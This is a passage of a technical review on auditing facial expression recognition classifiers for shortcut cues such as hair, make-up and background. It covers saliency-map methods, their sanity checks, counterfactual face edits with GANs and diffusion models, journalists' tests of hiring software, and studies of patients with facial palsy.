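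The lowered brow in the upper right counts against happiness, so that region's total of −0.8 becomes zero. The lower left has the highest value, but the map cannot show how much of it comes from the lips and how much from the hair.

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the map look much more detailed than it is. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026), the grid had 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, which was too coarse to separate individual fingers. A network that halves the resolution of a 48-pixel FER2013 picture four times ends with a grid of three by three cells. At that scale, a cell on the forehead will usually include some hair.

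In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) applied several methods to VGG-Face, the network that Weitz and colleagues had fine-tuned, and found that Grad-CAM mostly highlighted a large area in the centre of the face. Such a map is useful for finding a dog in a garden but adds little when the photograph is already cropped around a face. Grad-CAM also gives each filter a single weight for the whole image. According to *FAME* (2026), this assumes that the network pools its final grid, which networks for recognising people do not do, and their Grad-CAM maps are spatially inconsistent.

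### Summarising thousands of maps

John and colleagues covered small patches of each face in turn and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. They then mapped the results onto a standard frontal face and averaged them. General patterns appeared with 100 random images, and the average hardly changed after 1,000. The most important area was between the eyebrows for a network trained on expressions, and at the corners of the eyes for one trained on gender. A small trial with and without eye make-up suggested that the gender network relied on make-up. However, the procedure only covers patches of the face, so its maps can't show how much a network relies on hair or background.

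*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) divides each picture into 19 regions, including hair, neck, clothing, hats and background as well as the nose and lips. If a dataset has no hand-drawn outlines of these regions, a second network draws them. For each region, the tool calculates the mean Grad-CAM value per pixel, then averages it over all the pictures in which the region appears. It also displays the patches with the most weight, so an analyst who finds the hair region highlighted can check whether the patches show mostly blond hair.

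Dividing by area deals with the main weakness of μ but creates the opposite one. If the hair covers 30% of a picture with an average value of 0.1, and the lips cover 2% with an average of 0.9, the lips score nine times as high as the hair, even though the hair holds about 1.7 times as much of the total weight. A weak but widespread reliance on hair or background could therefore rank near the bottom.

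Sarridis and colleagues tested the tool on networks that classify gender or age rather than expression. They planted shortcuts by selecting CelebA pictures in which, for example, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. The tool ranked the planted region first in six of twelve such tests, and the region's average rank was 2.25. The worst results were for gender networks trained with glasses as the shortcut, where the planted region ranked sixth, and with earrings, where it ranked fifth. In the glasses test, the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few people with glasses, though Grad-CAM's coarse grid would also make it hard to distinguish glasses from the eyes behind them.

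A low rank may not mean that the tool failed, because a network may not use a planted cue. In the earrings test, Sarridis and colleagues suspect that the network used lipstick instead, which often accompanies earrings and is easier to learn. When they planted two cues at once, the better-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67, as would happen if most networks relied on the easier cue. For a gender network trained on CelebA without planted cues, the lips scored highest and the hair ranked 18th out of 19. Because of how the score treats large regions, this does not establish that the network ignored hair.

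### Comparing one map with another

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, developed a score for how similar two maps are. They scale each map so that its values add up to one. If a_i and b_i are the two values in cell i, the score is

Σ a_i b_i / Σ ((a_i + b_i)/2)²

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. If one map has half its weight on the mouth and half on the eyes, and the other has half on the mouth and half on the hair, the score is 0.25/0.375, or about 0.67. One map can also be the outline of a region, such as the hair.

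They first tried it on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, where lower overlap between the maps and the bird's outline went with lower accuracy. When the background was unrelated to the kind of bird in training, the overlap was 0.72, and accuracy on the worst-recognised combination of bird and background was 81%. When the background always matched the bird in training, the overlap fell to 0.42 and this accuracy to 21%.

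Among the maps for CelebA's other attributes, the lipstick map most closely matched the map for the "Male" label, at 0.94. The lipstick map had weight on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, so the network was probably using apparent gender to help predict lipstick.

A score can also be high just because two attributes occupy the same part of the face. Glasses scored 0.86, although the network's answers for glasses and gender were only weakly correlated. So Serianni and colleagues trained separate gender networks on people with and without glasses. For people with glasses, the weight for gender moved to the mouth, which suggests that the original network had used different features around the eyes for the two attributes.

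Serianni and colleagues found that the network's predictions of blond hair and wavy hair had similar correlations with its predictions of gender (0.34 and 0.37), but the map for blond hair was more similar to the gender map (0.72) than the map for wavy hair was (0.65). They retrained the network on subsets of CelebA in which hair and gender were more weakly or more strongly associated. The similarity to the gender map rose and fell with this association for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair.

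They suggest that the cause is a confounder, an unlabelled property of the pictures that correlates with both blond hair and gender. Hair length and the amount of visible hair are both plausible candidates, since earlier researchers had found them to be hidden biases in CelebA. Alternatively, Sarridis and colleagues point out that eyebrow colour correlates with hair colour, so a network may use the eyebrows to identify blond hair, and the gender map is also strong there. The overlap would then be another coincidence of location, like the one with glasses.

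If the confounder is real, it matters for expression datasets too. A team could balance its smiling and unsmiling pictures by gender and still leave an association between smiling and hair length, because nobody had labelled hair length.

### Maps that mostly stay on the face

However, the FER2013 network of Khaireddin and Chen, whose maps mostly left out hair and background, was one of the most accurate of its time. Its training may have helped. Khaireddin and Chen shifted the pictures by up to a fifth of their width, took smaller crops from them and erased random parts of the crops, all of which make it harder for a network to rely on a cue that always appears in the same corner.

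In one of their examples, the map covers almost all of a woman's face, and they count this as a success. The same map might do badly by Rieger's standard, because most of a face lies outside the box for any one action unit. The two studies differ more in their criteria for a good map than in their findings about how networks behave.

In a much larger comparison, Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained their twelve networks on five collections of posed expressions and averaged the LIME maps on a standard face, with 6,000 maps for each expression. The regions they describe as important are all on the face. The mouth stands out for happiness, the nose and mouth for disgust, and the eyes and the area around the mouth for surprise. For anger, importance is spread over most of the face.

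They then compared the average maps with masks of the areas where the action units for each expression occur. The overlap (the area shared by map and mask divided by the area covered by either) averaged only 0.25. It was highest for disgust (0.42) and lowest for fear (0.18). About 41% of the highlighted area lay inside the mask. This measure is similar to μ and has the same weakness, since it depends on how much of the picture the mask covers.

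Gaya-Morey and colleagues interpret this as limited agreement between networks and human perception, but the masks record where muscles move according to a coding manual, and nobody measured where people look. A low overlap also does not imply a shortcut. The maps for happiness correctly centre on the mouth, yet their overlap is just 0.19, partly because the networks made little use of the creases around the nose. Overlap did not correlate with accuracy either. The least accurate network, at 74%, had the second-highest overlap of the twelve.

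These results make it unlikely that every FER network relies mainly on hair or background. They are weaker evidence about networks trained on photographs from the web, because they come from cropped, posed faces with little hair or background to exploit.

### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

All these studies assume that an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new map at each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

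Plain gradient maps, which record how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same while the network lost everything it had learned, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

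Methods that multiply each pixel's value by its gradient fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. In some networks, a common form of LRP is equivalent to this multiplication. This could also explain why Weitz's two BioVid images had nearly identical LRP maps although the network gave different answers. Eyes, nostrils and lips have strong contrast, so they could stand out in such maps whatever the network had learned. However, Weitz and colleagues mostly used another variant of LRP, so this explanation is only a possibility.

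The resemblance largely disappeared when Adebayo and colleagues kept positive and negative values apart. This is somewhat reassuring about μ, which counts only positive relevance. Rieger and colleagues could have made μ more informative by also computing it for the same network with random weights. That baseline would reflect the size of the box and the brightness of the background, and any excess over it would come from training.

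*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images used. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed, highlighting the right object and giving a different map for an untrained network. In an ordinary photograph, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the main object for different reasons. A face crop is an extreme case because one large object is always in the middle. A method that fails on such images may still be useful, but someone looking at the map cannot tell what training contributed.

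### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A map may depend on the network's weights and still fail to reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one case, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other pictures changed the network's answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time. For ordinary networks, this rate had to be below 10%.

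Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, even for networks that did not use it. The maps for dogs scored between 0.71 and 0.88 when the network relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 when it did not, on a scale where 1 means the map marks only the tag. An object seems to attract weight just by being conspicuous. The tests did not include LIME, LRP or Grad-CAM, but the results are a reason to be careful with a highlighted fringe or a bright patch of background.

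When the pictures contained no tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong with the network. Reliance on a blurred background was harder to detect, and the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for. A similar problem could easily occur in expression data, for instance if professional portraits had both more smiles and more blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a network that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. With gradient maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

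A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation do this.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments reached different conclusions about whether a saliency map can reveal a shortcut that is absent from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. When the network misclassified a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM did not expose this reliance, and the paper argues that no method restricted to the test image could. Its own method traces the decision to influential training images, where the patch is visible.

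The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to tell cars from cats, with a small white square in the top left corner of every car picture. On pictures with the square, the saliency map peaked on it 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. On pictures without it, the map still peaked in the empty corner 56% of the time with plain gradients and 92% with Grad-CAM. With only two categories, a missing square is itself evidence for "cat", which may be why the corner mattered even when it was empty. An unexplained hot spot in an empty corner is a useful warning, but the sheep experiment shows that the absence of one proves little.

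Checks of the maps themselves are also becoming routine. For the Bangla sign-language system, researchers randomised the last layers of the network, and the Grad-CAM map became nearly uniform. They also removed the highlighted pixels step by step from 200 test images and compared the effect with removing random pixels. A related method gave neater maps, confined to the fingers, but they kept the broader Grad-CAM maps because the network drew evidence from the whole hand, and the neater maps would have made it look more selective than it was.

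Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, turned the comparison of maps into a statistical test that requires three networks. In their CelebA example, the network under audit predicts hair colour. The second also predicts hair colour, but is trained on data in which hair colour and gender are roughly unrelated. The third predicts gender. The researchers divide the images into regions and rank the regions by importance for each network. They then remove from the first and third rankings whatever the second can explain. If what remains is still correlated, the audited network is probably relying on the regions that reveal gender. The test avoids having to decide by hand which parts of a face ought to matter.

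The 2025 version combines the rankings of all the test images, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the networks image by image and groups results with similar patterns. Across five datasets, including CelebA, the researchers found several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. They also tested whether the regions mattered by masking them or suppressing the corresponding signals inside the network. Classification became substantially worse when they did this to the regions relevant to the task.

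The method still depends on someone choosing in advance which attribute to test, because the third network requires labels for that attribute. An auditor could use it to check whether an expression classifier relies on gender, but not whether it relies on a property that nobody recorded, such as hair length in CelebA.

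## Changing hair, make-up or background to see whether the answer changes

The experiments with tagged X-rays showed that a conspicuous object can score highly on an attribution map even when it doesn't affect the network's answer. A counterfactual edit, such as adding lipstick, is a more direct test. If the answer changes while the rest of the picture stays the same, the answer depends on the lipstick.

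Changing a person's hair is a better test than covering it with one of LIME's grey patches, but it is hard to do by hand. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that an earlier team altered skin colour in photographs of real people but considered it too laborious to do the same for hair length. Generative models, which learn from real photographs how to produce new ones, have made such edits much easier.

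### Finding the direction that adds lipstick

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier they had trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs to detect smiling. They chose this task partly because it has benign uses, such as picking the best picture from a series. They distinguish smiling from being happy. The classifier labelled 89.3% of the photographs correctly.

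To make the edits, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on CelebA. A GAN has a generator network, which turns a list of random numbers called a latent code into a picture of a face, and a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. The two are trained against each other until the generated faces look realistic. After training, a small change to the latent code usually makes a small change to the face.

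Nothing in this training reveals which change to the code adds lipstick. Denton and colleagues therefore trained a third network, an encoder, to work backwards from a picture to its code, and used it to estimate codes for CelebA's labelled photographs. For each attribute, they then fitted a flat boundary between the codes of pictures with the attribute and the codes of pictures without it. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the shortest way across. If z is a face's code, G is the generator and d is this direction, scaled to a length of one, the edited picture is

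G(z + λd)

where λ runs from −1 to 1. Positive values add the attribute and negative values remove it.

Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 2 separates faces with lipstick from faces without it. The direction perpendicular to this line is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. A face with the code (0, 0) lies on the side without lipstick. One full step in this direction moves it to (0.6, 0.8), where 3z₁ + 4z₂ is 5, so the generator should now draw the face with lipstick.

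Denton and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. Score sensitivity is the average change in the classifier's score for smiling, f, which lies between 0 and 1:

S(d) = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

Classification sensitivity counts changed answers. If y is 1 when the classifier's answer is "smiling" and 0 when it is "not smiling", then

S¹→⁰(d) = P(y(G(z + d)) = 0, given that y(G(z)) = 1)

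and S⁰→¹(d) is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.

The average change in score and the share of labels that change can give different results. Suppose four faces have scores of 0.90, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, and an edit changes the middle two to 0.45 and 0.55. The average change is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5, half the faces labelled smiling and half those labelled unsmiling switch labels.

### Beards, lipstick and youth

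The researchers generated faces from random codes and took one full step in each direction. For six attributes, they reported the share of answers that changed.

| Edit | Smiling to not smiling | Not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Make younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Remove beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Add heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

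The imbalance in these results is more informative than their size. Any edit will change some answers, because some faces lie close to the threshold, but an edit that only disturbed the picture should change answers in both directions at similar rates. Adding lipstick changed the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" nearly ten times as often as the reverse. Adding a goatee and removing a beard had nearly opposite effects, as expected if the classifier treats facial hair as evidence against a smile.

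The attributes are harder to rank because steps of length one in the code can change the picture by different amounts. The lipstick edit, for example, may have been visually stronger than the youth edit. Denton and colleagues also found that the score changed roughly in proportion to the step's length, so a longer step would probably have changed more answers.

They plotted sensitivity for all of CelebA's attributes, including several for hair, but did not report figures for the hair results. They illustrate the blond hair edit and list it among those that changed the classifier's output without changing the expression. This is evidence that hair colour can matter, but it does not show how often. They introduce their method by asking whether the prediction would change if a person's hair were longer. However, CelebA has no label for hair length, so the codes cannot be split into two groups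 by length to fit a boundary between them.

The classifier's errors on real photographs follow the same pattern for make-up and beards:

| CelebA photographs | Accuracy | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lipstick | 90.3% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Without lipstick | 88.3% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| With a goatee | 88.6% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| Without a goatee | 89.4% | 14.7% | 6.7% |

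Accuracy differs by no more than two percentage points, but the classifier missed smiles nearly twice as often on people with goatees as on people without them, and it was more likely to label an unsmiling face as smiling if the person wore lipstick. These error rates compare different people, so they would not establish a shortcut on their own. The edits make a shortcut more plausible because they are meant to compare each face with an altered version of the same face.

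An edit does not show how the classifier came to use the cue. Smiling correlates strongly with several other attributes in CelebA, so the classifier could have learned the cue from the mix of photographs. Or the annotators may have been more likely to see a smile on a face with make-up. Adding photographs of unsmiling people with lipstick would help in the first case but not in the second, because the same annotators would mislabel some of the new photographs too.

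### When the edit also changes the mouth

The generator learned from the same biased photographs as the classifier. If people wearing lipstick smile more in those photographs, editing a face to add lipstick may also raise the corners of the mouth. The classifier would then change its answer in correct response to the smile, and the researchers would mistake the change for a shortcut.

In the two-number example, suppose that the direction (1, 0) adds a smile. The lipstick direction, (0.6, 0.8), has a component of 0.6 along the smile direction, so each full step towards lipstick is also 0.6 of a step towards smiling.

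Denton and colleagues took two precautions. When they fitted the boundary for an attribute, they made sure smiling was equally common in the groups with and without it, and also balanced CelebA's "Male" label. They then looked at the edited faces. The direction for high cheekbones clearly changed the mouth, so they disregarded its effect on the classifier. They judged that the expression stayed the same for youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy make-up.

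These precautions are reasonable for a first demonstration, but neither is very strong. CelebA's label records only whether a person is smiling, so one group could still have broader smiles after the label is balanced. The researchers also knew which edit they were looking at, and a lift of the lip corners too small for them to notice could still move a borderline face across the threshold. They acknowledge that a larger test with many human judges had yet to be done.

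Editing a face to look younger may also remove real evidence of a smile if it smooths the wrinkles beside the eyes, even if the mouth stays the same. This could explain why making faces younger mostly changed the classifier's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling". The classifier might be relying on age, or it might be responding correctly to weaker signs of a smile around the eyes.

Editing one appearance cue can also change others. Adding heavy make-up visibly changed some people's hair, so part of the 12.4% for make-up may be due to hair. This matters little if the aim is to find out whether the classifier uses anything other than the expression, but it matters a great deal to an engineer deciding which photographs to add to the training set.

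Balakrishnan and colleagues addressed these problems more systematically, although they studied gender classification, where hair length plays a different role. They first removed the overlap between directions. In the example, subtracting the smiling component from the lipstick direction turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) when rescaled to length 1. A step in the new direction no longer moves the code towards a smile. However, this correction depends on how accurately the smiling direction is estimated, and a real face may not change along such straight lines.

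They therefore also paid people to rate every edited picture for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and realism. They used these ratings, rather than the intended edits, as the correct labels. For example, if a picture was meant to show a woman but the raters saw a man, they labelled it as a man.

Researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, varying skin colour, hair length and gender within each set. After removing children and unsuitable images, they tested two classifiers on the remaining 5,335 pictures. Errors were more common for women with shorter hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men. But lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gave him a beard, which made his gender easier to recognise and may have hidden an effect of the hair. Unintended changes can therefore hide a shortcut as well as make one seem to exist.

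A researcher could use the same procedure for FER by asking people to rate the expression before and after each edit, and discarding any pair whose ratings differ. The raters should not see the two versions side by side, since they might guess what the edit was for. Even then, the ratings could be misleading if people themselves see more of a smile on a face with lipstick.

Another useful control is an edit that should make no difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) compared edits of hair and skin with simple geometric changes to the picture, using a classifier trained on CelebA's attractiveness label. Giving people both brown hair and pale skin raised their chance of being labelled attractive more than any other change, while the geometric changes revealed no skin-colour bias. Because hair and skin were changed together, the result does not show how much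 of the effect comes from hair. Attractiveness is also a matter of taste, and hair is arguably part of it, whereas hair colour has no bearing on whether someone is smiling.

### Changing apparent gender in seven steps

Denton and colleagues left CelebA's "Male" label out of their edits because, they argued, editing it would change a set of features that people associate with gender. They recommended editing visible characteristics such as beards instead. In *Gender Slopes*, by contrast, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited apparent gender and race directly, in small steps.

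They also criticised the earlier method for using a GAN trained without labels, whose code mixes gender, age and race together. Their own editor starts from a real photograph, which an encoder compresses into a description. They train a second network to predict the person's gender from that description, and train the encoder to leave gender out so that the prediction fails. A decoder then rebuilds the face from the description and a separate number for gender, which the researchers can set.

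The researchers added two safeguards. During training, the editor also received separate numbers for properties such as smiling and age, and the researchers kept these fixed when they changed gender or race. They then copied only the edited facial skin back into the original photograph, which is a much stronger safeguard than a visual check because it rules out any change to the hair or background. The first safeguard depends on how well the editor has learned to separate smiling from gender, so the mouth may still change slightly.

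Joo and Kärkkäinen collected 64,500 pictures of people in 129 occupations through image searches and produced more than 300,000 edited versions, with seven steps for gender and five for race. They sent these to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they calculated the share of pictures that received it at each step, y_k, and divided this by the share at the middle step, y_c:

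z_k = y_k / y_c

They then fitted a straight line to these values. Its slope shows how strongly the label depends on the edited property, and a slope of zero means the edit makes no consistent difference.

Most of the labels that varied with gender were occupations. Clarifai's "film director" label became more frequent as faces looked more masculine (slope 0.34), while "secretary" became less frequent (slope −0.27). No label for smiling or emotion appears in the gender results, but this is only weak evidence that such labels were unaffected, because Joo and Kärkkäinen listed only labels with slopes beyond ±0.03 and strong statistical support. The test also could not detect whether a service associates long hair with smiling, because the hair never changed.

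Race did affect two emotion-related labels. Clarifai assigned "cheerful" and "happiness" more often as faces looked more Black, with slopes of −0.044 and −0.034. These effects are small: if 100 pictures received "cheerful" at the middle step, a slope of −0.044 implies about 109 at the Black end of the scale and 91 at the white end. "Musician", "singer" and "music" shifted in the same direction, so the service may have learned to associate Black faces with pictures of performers, who often look cheerful. However, these labels describe a whole photograph, and the services were not dedicated FER systems.

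### Newer ways to edit a face

Since 2023, diffusion models have become a common alternative to GANs for editing photographs. They turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. Their main advantage for an audit is that a researcher can mark one area, such as the hair, and have the model repaint only that area to match a description such as "short grey hair". This doesn't require a labelled collection for each property, so hair length is no harder to test than hair colour. Researchers can also edit real photographs from an FER test set, which avoids the question of whether results for generated faces apply to real ones.

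Repainting one area also makes it easier to keep the expression fixed. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture and slightly alter even the unmarked parts when they restore it to full size. If the researcher copies the original pixels back into those parts, as Joo and Kärkkäinen did with hair and background, the eyes and mouth stay exactly the same. Any change in the classifier's answer must then come from the repainted area.

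This works well for hair and backgrounds, but not for lipstick or a moustache, which cover the part of the face that forms a smile. Editors that redraw the whole picture from a written instruction, such as "make her hair blond", may also change her expression. Diffusion models have learned from photographs on the web and can reproduce the associations found in them. Software that measures action units could flag altered expressions automatically, but it may itself respond to make-up or beards. Edits near the mouth still need ratings by people who do not know the purpose of the study.

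### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Researchers can also change the scene in front of the camera. In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, did this with software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that assessed job applicants from videos. The software scored personality, not emotion, rating applicants on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

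*Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a brochure by Bayerischer Rundfunk, describes how the journalists made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress answered the same interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people. In both cases, the journalists changed one factor at a time.

The brochure describes some of the resulting differences as considerable but gives no scores. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports their direction:

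| Change | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|
| Actress wears glasses | Less conscientious |
| Actress wears a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Darker video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changes to the sound made little difference, even though the software was supposed to take the voice into account.

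The bookshelf result is the most convincing of these because the journalists could compare two versions of the same recording. The man's face, words and gestures were identical, so only the background could explain the difference. The glasses and the headscarf required new performances, and an actress cannot reproduce every movement of her face. She may well have smiled slightly more in one take than in another. Several takes in the same outfit would show how much the scores vary for this reason alone. The darker video shows that the software responded to brightness, but it cannot show how the software treated people with darker skin, since poor lighting also darkens a picture.

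Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview", such factors are part of the assessment. The company was defending the cues as legitimate rather than denying that its software used them. Recruiters probably do form impressions from glasses and bookshelves, and if the software learned from people's impressions of videos, it may have reproduced those impressions faithfully. But an applicant does not become more conscientious when someone digitally adds a bookshelf, so a score that rises as a result cannot be measuring conscientiousness accurately.

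The reply also fits poorly with how the company presented the product to applicants. *Template external applicant*, a letter that Retorio wrote for employers to send out, promises an unbiased assessment and compares the software to a colleague who "is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". Glasses and bookshelves are not on that list, but few applicants would expect them to affect an unbiased assessment. Retorio's *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes the company as a coaching platform for sales, service and leadership.

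Bayerischer Rundfunk also ran a similar test on four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Two of them gave low scores to a bare-chested male reporter on video. When he put on a black bra, both rated the video as highly suggestive, although he was more covered. The broadcaster concluded that the services had learned from their training examples to react to the bra itself.

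Neither test shows that FER systems respond to clothing or furniture. The usual cropping would remove nearly all of a bookshelf, but glasses and the edge of a headscarf would remain, and anyone with a camera and access to an FER system could test their effect in the same way. The person photographed would need to hold a neutral expression, or the tester could add the glasses digitally to a single photograph to keep the face exactly the same.

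## Patients with one-sided facial paralysis

Damage to one of the two facial nerves can weaken or paralyse half of the face (unilateral facial palsy). When a patient smiles, one corner of the mouth may rise much less than the other. In 2024, researchers in Jena, Germany, published two studies of how FER classifiers respond to such faces. *The Power of Properties*, by Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, looked for links between two classifiers' outputs and properties such as age, gender and facial symmetry. *Facing Asymmetry*, by the same team, varied the symmetry of computer-generated faces and measured the effect on 17 classifiers.

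### Smiles the classifiers missed

Both studies used recordings of 36 healthy volunteers and 36 patients. The volunteers followed video instructions to imitate six basic emotions, and each expression was labelled with the emotion requested. The patients followed a similar procedure, but the studies compared the two groups only on happiness. All the patients had a long-standing palsy with synkinesis, in which muscles on the affected side contract when the person tries to move others. For example, an eye may narrow during a smile.

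The six classifiers trained on FER2013 recognised an average of 97.40% of the healthy volunteers' smiles, but 58.25% of the patients'.

The other classifiers gave less consistent results. Of all 17, twelve did worse on the patients and three did better, including two of the three trained on RAF-DB. One of these, PosterV2, recognised 38% of the patients' smiles but only 9% of the healthy people's. Two versions of another network, HSEmotion, recognised no smiles in either group, although in *The Power of Properties* HSEmotion had recognised 88% of the volunteers' smiles and 66% of the patients'. *Facing Asymmetry* gives no reason for this, but the researchers may have prepared the pictures differently or matched the outputs to the wrong emotion names.

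PosterV2's failure on healthy faces suggests that something about the recordings also matters. The researchers filmed the volunteers with an Intel depth camera, but they recorded the patients with a 3D scanner and turned the scans into frontal views. Any comparison between the groups therefore also compares two kinds of image.

### Same instruction, different output

*The Power of Properties* tests whether a classifier's output still depends on a property once the true label is fixed. Fixing the label matters because groups may have made different expressions. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures of women show smiles, against 20 of 100 pictures of men, and a network gives happiness a score of 0.9 for every smile and 0.1 for every other picture. The women's average is then 0.74 and the men's 0.26, although the network treats everyone alike. Among smiles only, the difference disappears. If Ŷ is the output,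 X the property and Y the label, the output is independent of the property when

P(Ŷ | X, Y) = P(Ŷ | Y)

A significant departure from this suggests that the network uses the property or something that accompanies it.

Because no single test can control false positives for every kind of data, the researchers applied three statistical tests of this condition and reported the tests' consensus at p < 0.01. They examined twelve properties and two classifiers, ResidualMaskNet and HSEmotion-7, each with seven outputs (the six emotions and neutral). For nine of the properties, the number of outputs with a significant link was as follows.

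| Property | ResidualMaskNet | HSEmotion-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Gender | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Weight | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Facial palsy | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity of the two halves of the face | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Electrodes on the face | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Electrodes digitally removed | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Participant's number | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Recording session | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

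The study's headline figure is that up to 91.25% of changes in the classifiers' behaviour are significant. This refers to ResidualMaskNet, for which 73 of the 84 combinations of property and output passed the test. But 73 out of 84 is 86.9%, and 91.25% would be correct for 73 out of 80. Similarly, HSEmotion-7's 70 out of 84 is printed as 87.50% but is actually 83.3%.

Even the corrected percentages don't measure how many predictions change or by how much. The combinations also aren't independent, since a drop in a network's output for happiness must raise another output. Facial palsy affected all seven outputs, but the patients' pictures showed only smiles, so the result can't establish how the classifiers handle a patient's anger or sadness.

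The participant's number is a useful check because it is only an identifier and cannot be seen in a picture, yet it was significant for 12 of the 14 outputs. The collection has 8,952 pictures of only 72 people, and pictures of the same person resemble one another, so almost any number assigned to a person may correlate with differences between faces. The same could be true of age, weight and gender. A test that kept each person's pictures together would better show how strong the evidence is.

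HSEmotion-7 gave men lower scores for disgust, and ResidualMaskNet gave women higher scores for happiness. University of Jena's *The gender view of AI* presents these results to a general audience, and Computer Vision Group Jena's *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI* (2026) describes gender, age and symmetry as skewing the models' predictions. The study itself is more careful and says that its observations do not necessarily indicate harmful biases. Labelling faces by the emotion people were told to pose avoids annotation bias, but if the men posed disgust less convincingly, a network that judged every expression correctly would also give them lower scores.

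Gender is unlikely to explain ResidualMaskNet's poor results for patients. Women made up 28 of the 36 patients and 19 of the 36 volunteers, so a tendency to give women higher happiness scores should have helped the patients.

### Electrodes on the face

Researchers often study facial muscles with surface electromyography, which records the muscles' electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The healthy volunteers repeated their expressions with about 60 electrodes and their wires attached. The researchers then digitally removed the electrodes from copies of these pictures.

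| Accuracy | No electrodes | Electrodes attached | Digitally removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualMaskNet, all six emotions | 58.5% | 33.7% | 46.1% |
| ResidualMaskNet, surprise | 65.6% | 98.2% | 47.5% |
| ResidualMaskNet, disgust | 60.4% | 0.0% | 44.1% |
| HSEmotion-7, all six emotions | 72.5% | 45.2% | 56.5% |
| HSEmotion-7, happiness | 87.9% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

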